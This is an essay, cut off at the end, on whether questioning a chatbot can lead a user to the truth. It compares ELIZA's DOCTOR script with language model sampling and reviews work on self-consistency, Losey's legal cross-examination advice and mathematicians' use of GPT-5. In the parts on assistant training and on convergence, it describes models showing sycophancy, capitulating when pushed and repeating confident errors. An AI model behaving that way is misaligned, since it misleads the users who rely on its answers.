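# Can questioning a language model lead a user to the right answer? The argument, the objections and the comparison with ELIZA

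## ELIZA, language models and the meaning of convergence

A large language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to act as an assistant. People now ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, questions they once took to a search engine or a reference book. Some of the answers are false, and a false answer often reads as smoothly as a true one. A user who doubts an answer can repeat the question, then ask for reasons, then ask about anything that doesn't fit. Repeated questioning to test an answer is called cross-examination. Some people think a user who knows something about the subject can close in on the truth this way. Others think nothing ensures that, because a model may give the same false answer every time or change its answer when a user pushes back.

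A local historian wants to know when the railway reached her town, and a chatbot answers 1868. She doesn't know the year herself, but she knows that the station hotel opened in 1861, which would be odd if the station came seven years later. She mentions the hotel and asks where 1868 comes from. If the true year is 1859, her questions might lead her to 1859, or to 1861, or leave her with 1868 and a more convincing justification for it. She is a knowledgeable user in the sense that matters for this dispute, because she can check some of the model's claims without the model, though not the answer she wants.

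The usual comparison is with ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s and which many people call the first chatbot. People talked to it at length and some came away impressed, but they could not have learned a fact such as the date of a railway from it.

### How ELIZA produced its replies

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explained in detail how the program worked, with the stated aim of taking the magic out of it. A separate file, called the script, held the vocabulary and rules for one kind of conversation, and the program itself contained no English. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who mostly reflects patients' remarks back to them.

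ELIZA scanned the typed text from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords. Keywords could carry a rank, and the program tried the highest-ranking one first when forming a reply. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. Because "everybody" ranks higher, the program could answer "Who in particular are you thinking of" instead of echoing the sentence. After finding a keyword, the program deleted everything after the next comma or full stop, so it only worked on a single phrase or sentence.

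Each keyword had its own list of decomposition patterns, which the program tried in order until one fitted. Weizenbaum's example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me" and the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. The pattern splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A reassembly rule, WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU, then inserts the third part, "hate", into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program copies the verb unchanged and would do the same with any other verb.

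A pattern could have several reassembly rules. The program stored a number with the pattern to record which rule it had used last. Each time the pattern matched again, the program used the next rule, returning to the first only after it had used them all.

When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA usually printed a stock remark such as "Please go on", but it could also return to something the user had said earlier. Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program also stored a reworked copy of the sentence in a queue. If a later sentence had no keyword and a certain counter stood at the right value, the program printed the oldest item in the queue as its reply. The published sample conversation ends this way. The user types only "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here, which she had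 mentioned at the start of the session.

Suppose a user who wants a fact types "What is the capital of France", without a question mark because the MIT system interpreted that character as a command to delete the line. Of the six words, only "what" is in the DOCTOR dictionary. The only pattern for "what" is (0), which matches any text and has nine replies. The program prints the first, "Why do you ask". If the user types the question again, the program prints "Does that question interest you", and the third time it prints "What is it you really want to know".

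Pressing the program further would reveal nothing about the capital of France, whereas a witness who gave three different replies to one question would be worth pressing. The word "France" had no effect on the replies, because the pattern treated the whole sentence as one piece and none of the nine replies uses that piece. "What is the capital of Atlantis" would have produced the same lines in the same order, and the tenth request brings back "Why do you ask". From the replies, a user could work out at most how often the program had already used the list.

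The other moves of cross-examination are no more useful under the published rules. "How do you know" contains the keyword "how", which the script assigns to the same list of replies as "what", so a user who asks it next gets the fourth reply, "Are such questions much on your mind". ELIZA answers "Are you sure" with "Why are you interested in whether I am sure or not". If the user gives up and proposes an answer, "I think it is Lyon", ELIZA replies "You say you think it is Lyon", and it would respond the same way to Paris.

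The rotation is visible in the original code too. A printout of a slightly earlier version turned up in MIT's archives in 2021, and *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how they got it running on an emulated IBM 7094. In their transcript, the user types "your spoon is too big" four times and gets four replies, among them "Are you worried about someone elses spoon is too big". In the same session the user adds rules mid-conversation, a feature the 1966 paper mentions only in passing. So a user could have taught ELIZA to print "Paris" whenever "France" came up, but the user would have been the source of that fact.

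### The credit people gave it

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can profess ignorance without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has some purpose. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker supplies this assumption, along with any knowledge and insight they attribute to their partner. A puzzling reply may even raise the speaker's opinion of the partner, because the speaker invents a cleverer interpretation of it. The speaker loses this impression only when the rationalisations grow too large or start to contradict each other.

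Weizenbaum reported that some of his subjects were very hard to persuade that they were not dealing with a person. He thought ELIZA showed how easily a program can create an illusion of understanding, "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility", and he saw a danger in that. His secretary had watched him build the program and knew what it was, yet after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. In 1976 he was harsher, saying that brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*). Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine prints, and never meant to build a chatbot.

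The users were not foolish to assume that a strange answer had a point, since that is a sensible assumption in ordinary conversation. But because of this habit, a long and satisfying exchange can make a person more confident without giving them any grounds for it. Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, rather than just keep a conversation going. ELIZA could hardly meet this test, because it discarded every input except the few that went into its memory queue. He hoped for a successor that would store information about the world and show its user both what information it had and where that information ran out.

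### ELIZA was more than DOCTOR

He had made a start on that successor within about a year and a half. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) reported that a new program, also called ELIZA, had replaced the old one. It could evaluate mathematical expressions, store the results and use them later. In one demonstration, the user enters formulas for the area of a circle, a sphere and a square, adds that the radius of a ball is 10, and asks for the ball's area. The program has no record of what a ball is. It prints that assuming the ball is a circle is consistent, and asks whether to go on. When the user types no, the program offers the assumption that the ball is a sphere. The user types yes, and the program gives the area as 1256.6359, which is right to two decimal places. When the user then asks for the ball's diameter, the program immediately answers 20.

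This short cross-examination reached a correct answer because the user knew that balls aren't flat. The program could check whether an assumption clashed with its other entries, but it couldn't choose between assumptions that didn't. The idea that a ball is a circle was false but consistent with everything in the program's store. If the user had typed yes at that point, the circle formula would have given about 314, as it did a few lines later for a dish.

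Edwin Taylor, of MIT's Education Research Center, reversed the roles in a different script, a tutor that quizzes a student on how to synchronise a clock in New York with one in San Francisco. When the student proposes sending two light signals from a midpoint at the same time, the program replies that "same time" is the very notion that needs defining. This is a good objection, and Taylor supplied the physics behind it.

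Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) complain that sixty years of retelling have led people to confuse ELIZA with DOCTOR, which is only one of its scripts. They count at least five major versions of the program and list other scripts, including ARITHM, which was for teaching mathematics. In *Joseph Weizenbaum’s 1966 ELIZA recreated in C++*, the programmer anthay adds that even the 1966 version is Turing complete, so with a suitable script and enough memory it could carry out any computation a computer can.

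Nobody could get the capital of France out of ELIZA's DOCTOR script, but with other scripts a user could reach a fact if a person had entered it or the means of computing it. It is therefore an overstatement to say that nobody could ever have questioned ELIZA to a correct answer. Anyone who could read a script could also see which facts it contained. Language models, because they are trained on text, can answer a vast range of questions for which nobody wrote a rule, but nobody can open a file and read off which of their answers are right.

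### How a model produces a reply

People dispute whether a language model is at bottom a very large ELIZA, but we can describe how it works without settling that. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) cites Stephen Wolfram's description of the model as always trying to produce a "reasonable continuation" of the text so far. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses all these tokens to compute a score for every token that could come next, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

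The picking usually involves chance, and this is why the same question can get different answers. If s(w) is the score of token w, a common rule gives it the probability

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T),

where the sum runs over every possible token v, and T, the "temperature", is a number that the operator of the system sets. A low T concentrates the probability on the favourites.

Some invented figures for the railway question show the effect. In this example, each year is a single token, and at T = 1 the model gives 1868 a probability of 0.6, the true year 1859 a probability of 0.3, and 1861 a probability of 0.1. If the historian asks three times in separate conversations, the chance that all three answers match is 0.6³ + 0.3³ + 0.1³, or about 24 per cent, so she will probably notice that something is wrong. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the chance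 of three matching answers doubles to about 49 per cent. The model's training has not changed and 1868 is still false, but she is less likely to see the answers disagree. If the model had given 1868 a probability of 0.99 at T = 1, she would almost never see them disagree.

Those figures assume a new conversation each time. Within a single conversation, as Shrager points out in a footnote, each new token depends on the whole exchange so far, including the model's own replies. When the historian asks a second time in the same window, the model's input already contains the question, the answer 1868 and her evident dissatisfaction. The second answer is therefore not independent of the first. It may agree with the first because the first is in the input, or differ because she has signalled doubt.

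Her wording also matters. An empty challenge, such as "Are you sure?", expresses doubt without offering another answer. "Wasn't it 1861?" contains a supplied answer, which becomes part of the text that the model continues. ELIZA could also return a supplied answer, but only by copying it. A language model can use what it learned in training to argue for or against 1861.

A language model generates reasons by the same process as its answers. When the historian asks how it got 1868, it generates a plausible explanation, which need not describe the computation that produced the year. The explanation can still be useful if it names something she can look up, such as a railway company or an Act of Parliament.

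A language model trained only to predict text might continue "When did the railway reach the town?" with four more questions, as if writing a school worksheet, instead of answering it. To make the model work as an assistant, developers train it further, first on examples of good replies and then by reinforcing the kinds of reply that human raters or automatic graders score highly. After this training, the model tends to respond to "Are you sure?" by defending its answer, apologising or giving a new one. It can also show sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user's stated or implied view whether or not that view is right.

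Finally, Rapaport takes from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan a distinction between the language model and the chatbot system around it. For a doubtful user, the most important part of that system is often a search tool. The software runs a web search and pastes the results into the conversation, and the model continues from there. The reply may still misreport a page, but the historian can open the page herself and check the answer against something other than the model.

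### What it would mean to converge

Alan Turing discussed something similar to cross-examination. Rapaport recalls that Turing compared his imitation game to the viva voce, the oral examination that tests whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". Rapaport also borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett a contrast between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". In those cases the examiner wants to know something about the one who answers, but the historian wants to know the year and doesn't much care whether the chatbot understands railways.

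Convergence depends on what the user comes to believe. Here a* is the correct answer, u(n) is the answer she accepts after n follow-up questions, and m(n) is the answer the model gives at that stage. Her questioning converges if u(n) = a* from some follow-up onwards. She may accept wrong answers before then, and she may settle on a* even while m(n) is a different answer.

Convergence is easily confused with other things, such as the model repeating itself, so that m(n) stops changing. If the model answers 1868 ten times in a row, the answer is stable, but in the example it is also a persistent error, a false answer that the model repeats when asked again. A stable answer deserves some weight if true answers recur more often than false ones. Whether they do has to be tested by experiment, since it doesn't follow from the definition of convergence.

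Convergence can also mean that the user and the model come to agree, u(n) = m(n). The historian says that the line surely opened in 1861 along with the hotel, the model replies that she is right, and the conversation ends with a date that is two years off. If she was guessing, the model has only repeated her guess, though its reply looks like confirmation. The model's agreement is evidence for the date only to the extent that the model would have disagreed with a wrong one.

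A user's feeling of being sure can have little to do with anything the program contributed, as ELIZA's users show. Users of language models are most often misled by confident errors, which are false answers given with no sign of doubt. Detailed and orderly reasons for 1868 could take the historian from mild suspicion to conviction, raising her confidence at every step without changing u(n).

A user can observe repetition, agreement and confidence from inside the conversation, but not convergence, because convergence is defined in terms of a*, which the user doesn't have.

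The claim that questioning "reliably" leads to the truth is usually underspecified. Almost any method works sometimes, so a claim worth testing would name the kind of question, the kind of user, the model with its tools, and the manner and length of the questioning. It would also state a probability, for example that u(n) = a* in at least 95 cases out of 100 under those conditions. A convergence guarantee is stronger, because it is a proof that under stated conditions questioning ends at the correct answer with at least a known probability. A good record on past questions is evidence about similar questions, and it may be all that a sensible user needs, but it isn't a proof.

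Questioning a model helps only if the user ends up right more often than by accepting its first answers. If a model answers 95 per cent of some set of questions correctly at the first attempt, a user who believes it at once will already be right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose the user who questions the model adopts its last answer. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, s the share of wrong answers that questioning turns into right ones (self-correction), and c the share of right answers that it turns into wrong ones (capitulation). The final share of right answers is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s, which is greater than p only if (1 − p)s is greater than pc.

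This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If questioning corrects half of the 20 errors but also turns one in eight of the correct answers into a wrong one, it gains ten answers and loses ten. The more accurate the model is at the start, the more correct answers are lost through even a small rate of capitulation. A knowledgeable user can do better by not automatically accepting the last answer, but how far real users manage this has to be measured separately.

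Even if the average result were favourable, the historian would still have to decide when to stop. She has no way of recognising 1859 as the right year when she reaches it, so she has to rely on a sign she can see. For example, the answer might hold steady through five challenges, the reasons might fit the date of the hotel, or a page found by the search tool might give the same year. To judge how reliable a sign is, she would need to know how many of the conversations that end with it end on the right year.

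## The case that a knowledgeable questioner can find the truth

The historian wouldn't recognise the right year if she saw it, but she can notice when a wrong one clashes with something she knows. The case for cross-examination starts there. Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Lawyers, mathematicians, computer scientists and teachers each defend parts of it, mostly while describing how they use chatbots themselves. Assembled from those parts, it runs as follows:

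1. A language model has absorbed a great deal of true information from its training text.
2. True claims fit together, while invented ones tend to clash with something.
3. Each follow-up question is a fresh test of the answer.
4. A knowledgeable user can check some of the replies without the model.
5. So false claims drop out as the questioning goes on, and a claim that survives is probably true.

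### Where the premises come from, and why ELIZA fails them

*How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, offers the guess that when a model answers without first writing out any reasoning, it usually gives an answer because human texts such as Wikipedia gave that answer and training put extra weight on those texts. A column in Communications of the ACM similarly argues that a chatbot's reply reflects what many people say on a topic, which is useful if those people are coherent and diverse. But people copy one another's mistakes. If several guidebooks repeat 1868, the model has probably learned 1868. ELIZA's DOCTOR script, by contrast, contained nothing about railways.

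The idea that invented claims clash comes from the courtroom, where an examiner tries to lead a witness into contradictory statements. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models in *LM vs LM*. They expected an incorrect claim to be inconsistent with other claims that the same model generates. True claims can't contradict each other because they all describe the same world, but nothing ensures that an invented opening date will fit the date of the hotel, the company's accounts and the first timetable. Finding out how often false answers actually clash requires experiments. DOCTOR's replies to a factual question could never clash, because "Does that question interest you" asserts nothing that a later reply might contradict.

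A follow-up question is a fresh test of an answer if its result depends on whether that answer was true. When the historian asks which company built the line, the model has to make a new claim, which may not fit the 1868 date. DOCTOR answered such questions from a fixed rotation of replies, whatever the subject.

The statistician Andrew Gelman states the premise about outside checking most clearly in a blog post, *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* (2025). He was responding to Gary Smith, who had concluded that people who know the answer don't need a language model and people who don't know it can't trust one. Gelman accepted this as literally true but pointed to experts who don't know the answer but can test a proposed one by running code or looking it up.

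Smith had asked four chatbots about a version of noughts and crosses played on a grid turned 90 degrees, which is the same game. All four discussed whether a left or right turn would be harder for expert players, and their replies were so similar that comparing them would have revealed nothing. A reader of Gelman's blog then asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model of early 2025, a better question: which winning combination in the original game would not win in the new one? The model went through the cases correctly. When he asked again whether the games differed, it called them "essentially identical" mathematically but still claimed a difference in "cognitive load". He knew which question would expose the mistake because he already understood the game.

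Eliminating every false answer leads the user to the truth only if the model gives the true answer at some point. In *MAMLMs Still Epic Fail Open‑Book, Closed‑World, Finite‑List, Obvious Ground Truth Tasks*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) counted nine successive failures on a question with one definite answer, the line-up at the Ashford Meadow tournament in George R. R. Martin's *The Hedge Knight*. He could tell that each attempt was wrong, but the next one was wrong too. DOCTOR never proposed an answer, so its users had nothing to eliminate.

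Few people explicitly contrast language models with ELIZA, but a member of the Straight Dope message board who still runs ELIZA on a simulated PDP-10, a 1960s computer, does so in the thread *ChatGPT level of confidence*. The user writes that the two are "not the same at all", because language models can answer a series of complex questions and usually get them right. This fairly describes the difference in ability, but a program that answers most questions correctly can still mislead someone who keeps questioning it about the others.

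In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested ELIZA and three language models. Participants held five-minute conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then judged which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5, which had been told to adopt a humanlike persona, instead of the real person 73 per cent of the time. The participants weren't trying to establish any fact, so the result shows that a model can converse convincingly under questioning, which helps it persuade a user of a false answer as much as a true one.

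### Losey's version for lawyers

The American lawyer Ralph Losey gives the fullest practical version of this argument in *Cross-Examine Your AI* (December 2025). Courts had been sanctioning lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had made up. Losey mentions a database of almost seven hundred such decisions, kept by the French legal scholar Damien Charlotin. Losey tells lawyers to treat a chatbot like a consulting expert, who works in private and can be wrong without hurting the case, provided somebody tests the opinion before it reaches a judge.

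Losey offers five techniques for a lawyer questioning a model. First, the lawyer asks for the basis of the opinion, including the assumptions and authorities behind each step and the model's level of confidence in it. Second, the lawyer probes for uncertainty, for example by asking which part of the reasoning is weakest and what facts would change it. Third, the lawyer asks for the strongest argument on the other side, which Losey recommends because chatbots tend to agree with their users. Fourth, the lawyer tests consistency by having the model restate its analysis in a different structure and looking for contradictions between the two versions. Finally, the lawyer reads every case the model cited, confirms the quotations and checks that the law still stands.

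A capable model can write a strong case against a correct conclusion, so a lawyer who asks for a counterargument still has to judge which side is better.

Losey is optimistic about all this. Hallucinations, he writes, "collapse under even moderate questioning", and AI "becomes accurate under pressure". He supports these statements with three cases:

- A chatbot predicts that an employee has no relevant emails. Asked for its assumptions, it gives a generic picture of how companies work. The lawyer knows that this company sends its engineers into negotiations with customers, so the prediction is unsafe.
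- A chatbot produces a neat timeline for a claim that an employer retaliated against a worker. Asked which dates it inferred, it identifies two meetings whose order it guessed, and the lawyer goes back to the documents.
- A chatbot states that Paragraph 14 of a contract controls termination. Asked for the exact wording and any amendments, it reverses its answer.

Losey calls these examples hypotheticals. He wrote both the lawyer's questions and the chatbot's replies, and in each case the reply reveals the mistake. A real model might have listed false assumptions or marked the guessed dates as certain. The corrections also depend on information outside the conversation, namely the lawyer's knowledge of the company in the email case and the documents in the timeline case. In the contract case, the model changes its answer, but only someone who reads the contract can tell whether the new answer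 is better.

The same is true of his procedure as a whole, which ends with reading the sources. A lawyer who reads every cited case will find the invented ones with or without questioning the model first. The questions may save time or catch reasoning errors that a citation check would miss, but the article gives no figures separating their effect from that of the reading.

Losey's sequel, *AIs Debate and Discuss Losey's Last Article*, shows how much depends on that final step. He used Google's NotebookLM to make a video about his article, and according to the video, the appeal in *Park v. Kim* was dismissed because of fabricated cases. Losey caught the mistake and admitted that his own wording had invited it. He wrote that the appeal court had upheld a dismissal over fabricated cases filed in the lower court. But the court's opinion doesn't support that either. The lower court dismissed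 the suit because the plaintiff had defied orders to hand over evidence, and the fabricated case appeared in a brief on appeal.

### Mathematicians who can check the result

Mathematics suits the argument because checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. In *The QMA Singularity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2025) described getting a key step of a proof from GPT-5. He and Freek Witteveen had a matrix E(θ), a square table of numbers that depended on a parameter θ. They needed to show that its largest eigenvalue, a number describing how far the matrix can stretch a vector, couldn't start near 0 and then stay extremely close to 1 for long.

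The first answer took five minutes and looked plausible, but Aaronson could tell it was wrong. He told the model how he knew. It apologised and produced something better, and after a few more rounds, within half an hour, it suggested studying the function

Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = Σ 1/(1 − λᵢ(θ)),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. If any eigenvalue comes close to 1, its denominator comes close to 0 and the sum becomes enormous, so the function keeps track of exactly what they needed to control. Aaronson and Witteveen checked that it worked without any help from AI.

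In these rounds, Aaronson asked questions and also explained why each attempt failed, so part of the model's improvement came from what he told it. He thought he and Witteveen would have solved the problem themselves in a week or two, and described the model as useful for getting unstuck "if you otherwise know what you're doing".

Geoffrey Irving commented under the post that he had once made a conceptual mistake in a calculation, noticed it, and then asked GPT-5 the same question. The model made the same mistake and got the same wrong result, but solved the problem as soon as he pointed out the error. If he had asked before noticing the mistake, the matching results would have looked like confirmation. Another commenter, Sam Hopkins, had similar exchanges that mostly ended with the chat "totally off the rails" and arguments whose hidden bugs took a long time to find. Successes are more likely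 than failures to become blog posts, so we can't use a collection of such posts to estimate how often the method works.

A month later, *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (Jang and Ryu, 2025) answered an open question about a 1983 procedure for finding the lowest value of a function step by step. Mathematicians knew that the function's value approached its minimum quickly, but not whether the steps settled on a single point when many points share that minimum. According to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and benefits from such stories, Ryu guided the model through the problem on three consecutive evenings, from eight until midnight. He had picked a problem that others had tried to solve but that might have a short proof.

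The proof is short enough to show why its origin hardly matters. In the version with a continuous path X(t) instead of separate steps, suppose the path keeps returning close to two different lowest points, z₁ and z₂. Let h(t) be the squared distance from X(t) to z₁ minus the squared distance to z₂. Subtracting one known "energy" formula from another cancels the difficult terms and leaves

t h′(t) + 2h(t) = H(t),

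where H(t) tends to a limit. It follows that h(t) tends to a limit too. But whenever the path is close to z₁, h is close to −‖z₁ − z₂‖², and whenever it is close to z₂, h is close to +‖z₁ − z₂‖². A single limit can't equal both unless z₁ and z₂ are the same point. A mathematician can check every line of this while knowing nothing about the conversation that led to it.

A reader who knows one counterexample can reject a false proof without finding the faulty step. *Ask What ChatGPT Can do for Math. III* (2026), in the Canadian Mathematical Society's magazine CMS Notes, prints a fluent ChatGPT proof of a false statement about lattices. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a smallest element above both, called their join. The statement was that in a certain class of lattices, if an element a isn't a join of smaller elements and lies below the join of b and c, then a lies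 below b or below c. This fails in the five-element lattice with a bottom, a top and three unrelated elements a, b and c in between. The join of b and c is the top, so a lies below it, but a lies below neither b nor c.

Expertise doesn't always make the conversation go well. The set theorist Asaf Karagila asked ChatGPT to find a mistake he already knew about in a proof, and compares the exchange to having a "tech bro" explain his own research to him. Others use the model as the checker. According to a feature in Nature, the mathematical problem-solvers Price and Barreto routinely feed ChatGPT's proofs back into the chatbot and have it correct errors until it reports the proof as sound. But models still miss many errors and report some that don't exist, according to the same feature, so their approval is a weaker reason to stop than a person's check of the proof.

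### How much a surviving answer is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the argument's assumptions visible. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the historian is 70 per cent confident in a claim. A claim survives a follow-up if nothing in the reply clashes with it. True claims survive 95 per cent of the time, because models sometimes contradict correct answers, and false claims survive with probability f. If the claim survives n independent follow-ups, her belief should be

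0.7 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.7 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.3 × fⁿ).

With f = 0.5 and three follow-ups, this is 0.600/(0.600 + 0.0375), or about 94 per cent. With f = 0.9 it is only about 73 per cent.

| Follow-ups survived | Belief if false claims survive 50% of the time | Belief if false claims survive 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 82% | 71% |
| 2 | 89% | 72% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% |

Asking more questions helps little when false claims usually pass them. With f = 0.9, the historian would need about 36 passes in a row to reach 94 per cent, and even a true claim would have only a 16 per cent chance of passing all 36. A contradiction is more informative than a pass. A single failed follow-up would lower her belief from 70 to about 19 per cent if f = 0.5, and to about 54 per cent if f = 0.9.

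The calculation also assumes that the follow-ups are independent, so that a false claim that passes one is no more likely to pass the next. At the other extreme, if a claim that passes one follow-up is certain to pass the rest, three passes give her no more evidence than one, and her belief stays at 82 per cent in the favourable case.

Answers to follow-up questions in one conversation are not fully independent, because the model's input includes its earlier answers. In a Mastodon post, dpiponi compares a language model to a compulsive liar who hates being caught in an inconsistency. Once the liar has let slip that they were at home all weekend, every later story has to fit that fact. Starting a new conversation removes this constraint, and one of Gelman's readers found that answers tended to improve after a restart.

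A restart doesn't help with an error that the model learned in training. Suppose half of all false claims are inventions that pass a follow-up question 10 per cent of the time, and the other half are errors from the training text that pass 90 per cent of the time. The average pass rate is still 50 per cent, but passing three follow-ups now raises belief in a claim to only about 85 per cent, instead of 94. Most of the inventions fail early, so nearly all the false claims that remain are errors from the training text, which further questions will rarely expose.

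An outside check can do much better. If checking a contemporary newspaper would expose a false date 95 times in 100, finding that the date passes raises the historian's confidence in it from 70 to about 98 per cent. The check is this strong because the newspaper was written without the model or the guidebooks the model learned from.

### Questioning alone, or questioning to find what to check

The argument's four premises can support either a strong or a modest conclusion. The strong one is that a skilled user will reliably reach the right answer from the conversation alone. The modest one is that an informed user can learn from questioning where to check. Losey makes the strong claim in his slogans, but his instructions to read every case fit the modest one. The examples of Gelman's experts and Aaronson also fit the modest claim, since they tested the results themselves.

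Steve Hargadon's *Adversarial Inquiry* (2026) comes closer to the strong claim in one respect, because its method doesn't need a knowledgeable user. Hargadon regards much of models' training text as self-serving storytelling, and thinks people reach the truth mainly by exposing claims to opponents. So he has four agents in the chatbot Grok, called Investigator, Auditor, Contrarian and Judge, work on a question in turn. His instructions forbid suggesting that skilled users get better answers. But the Investigator has to start by finding the claim's earliest source, which lies outside the model. If all four agents run on one model, an error it learned in training could get past all of them. Hargadon's more elaborate version uses models from different companies.

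Mike Caulfield, who devised a widely taught method for checking claims online, has tested follow-ups more systematically than most. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, he reports over a thousand trials with Google's AI Mode, done while he was working with Google on teaching materials. Almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average, and asking for the evidence for and against a claim helped most. He graded the answers with a program he had built himself and gives no table of results, so the size of the effect is unclear. He also says users do not need to know the right answer beforehand, and he advises against asking "Are you sure?"

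In *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*, the software developer Willison (2025) highlights another of Caulfield's observations, that some wrong first answers were accurate summaries of incorrect web pages rather than inventions. A follow-up question that makes the system search further can bring in better pages. The improvement then comes from new evidence, unlike when a questioner catches a witness in a contradiction.

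In one of Caulfield's examples, he asked whether the company Bowlero was bad for bowling leagues. According to the reply, one busy Saturday of casual play can bring in about $60,000, more than a league brings in over a 36-week season. He noticed that many of the citations led to Reddit, and wrote that anyone with a serious purpose should trace the figure to its source. In a related post, *SIFT for AI*, he calls the output of such questions a preliminary map and reminds students to ground claims outside the model eventually.

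The modest claim requires only that the model's replies contain something the user can test. It can hold even if invented answers don't contradict themselves and the model's stated reasons aren't its real ones. If the historian asks where 1868 comes from and the model names an Act of Parliament, she can look for the Act. She may find that it doesn't exist, or that it authorised a line which opened years later. Either result is more useful to her than further assurances from the model.

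Finding the truth by questioning a model requires that the user be able to check something. By August 2026 DeLong suspected that all the real uses of language models have output that is very easy to check. In *Exploring Truly Useful Use Cases for "AI"?* (DeLong 2026), he tried a case where the output was hard to check, asking a model to teach him how a language model chooses the next word in a sentence about Richard III. The explanation gave the word "defeated" a 55 per cent chance and included a warning that every number in it was made up. DeLong thought the description of the mechanism was correct and that he had learned something from it, but he couldn't rule out that he only felt as if he had.

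## The case that nothing guarantees convergence

If the historian distrusts 1868, she can open a new conversation and ask again. With the invented figures used earlier, a hundred such conversations would produce 1868 about 60 times, the true year, 1859, about 30 times and 1861 about 10 times. She would then know the model's most probable answer, but that answer is false, and asking more times would only confirm that it is the most probable.

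### Asking the same model again

Suppose she puts a question with two possible answers, such as whether the railway came before the hotel, in 11 separate conversations and accepts the majority answer. If each reply is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6, 7, …, 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of 11. For p = 0.6 this comes to about 75 per cent, and for p = 0.4 to about 25 per cent. With 101 conversations the figures are about 98 and 2 per cent. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that the majority of a large enough group of independent voters is almost certainly right if each voter is right more than half the time. When each is right less than half the time, the same mathematics makes the majority almost certainly wrong.

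The historian can't tell from the replies whether the model leans towards the truth or the falsehood. She would expect seven votes for "before" and four for "after" if the railway came first and the model leans towards the truth, and equally if the railway came second and the model leans towards the falsehood.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls this kind of voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most common answer. In its test, two models attempted each problem in a mathematics benchmark nine times. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost to a more common wrong answer on 6.6 per cent of the problems. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that as more samples are taken, the chance that at least one is right keeps rising, but the chance of picking it out soon stops rising. In 11 conversations,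 the historian would have a 98 per cent chance of seeing 1859 at least once. She would still need a reason to prefer it, and the date of the hotel is only a partial reason, because 1861 fits the hotel too.

Voting can raise a model's average score while making it worse on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. For the better model, Qwen2.5-7B, taking the majority answer instead of a single random one raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent, but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions. For the other model, it lowered that chance on 65.7 per cent. Some of these losses are tiny, since a model that gets a question right one time in twenty loses only five points if the vote always goes wrong. On the worst question, the chance of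 a right answer fell by 47 points. Large gains on a minority of questions made up for these losses.

A stronger model can be more misleading in this respect, because it repeats itself more. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which 53 graduate students sampled models 50 times per question. On one set of science questions, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases, and in 48 per cent of those cases the repeated answer was wrong. On the same questions, the smaller gpt-4.1-mini was less consistent and about equally accurate. However, gpt-4.1 got only about half of these questions right, and a more accurate model would have fewer wrong answers to repeat. More consistent answers were also more often right in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test that Ding compared, though the correlation was weak for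 gpt-4.1.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering vary their answers less. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that, on open-ended questions, turning reasoning on cut the number of different answers to between 43 and 65 per cent of the original number. Reasoning also left fewer problems on which varied answers could have changed the result, so the loss of variety did less harm than those figures suggest. But a user who treats variation as a warning will get fewer warnings from a model that reasons.

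### Asking a second model

The historian could take the question to another company's model instead. How much its agreement would tell her depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both accept a given false claim as

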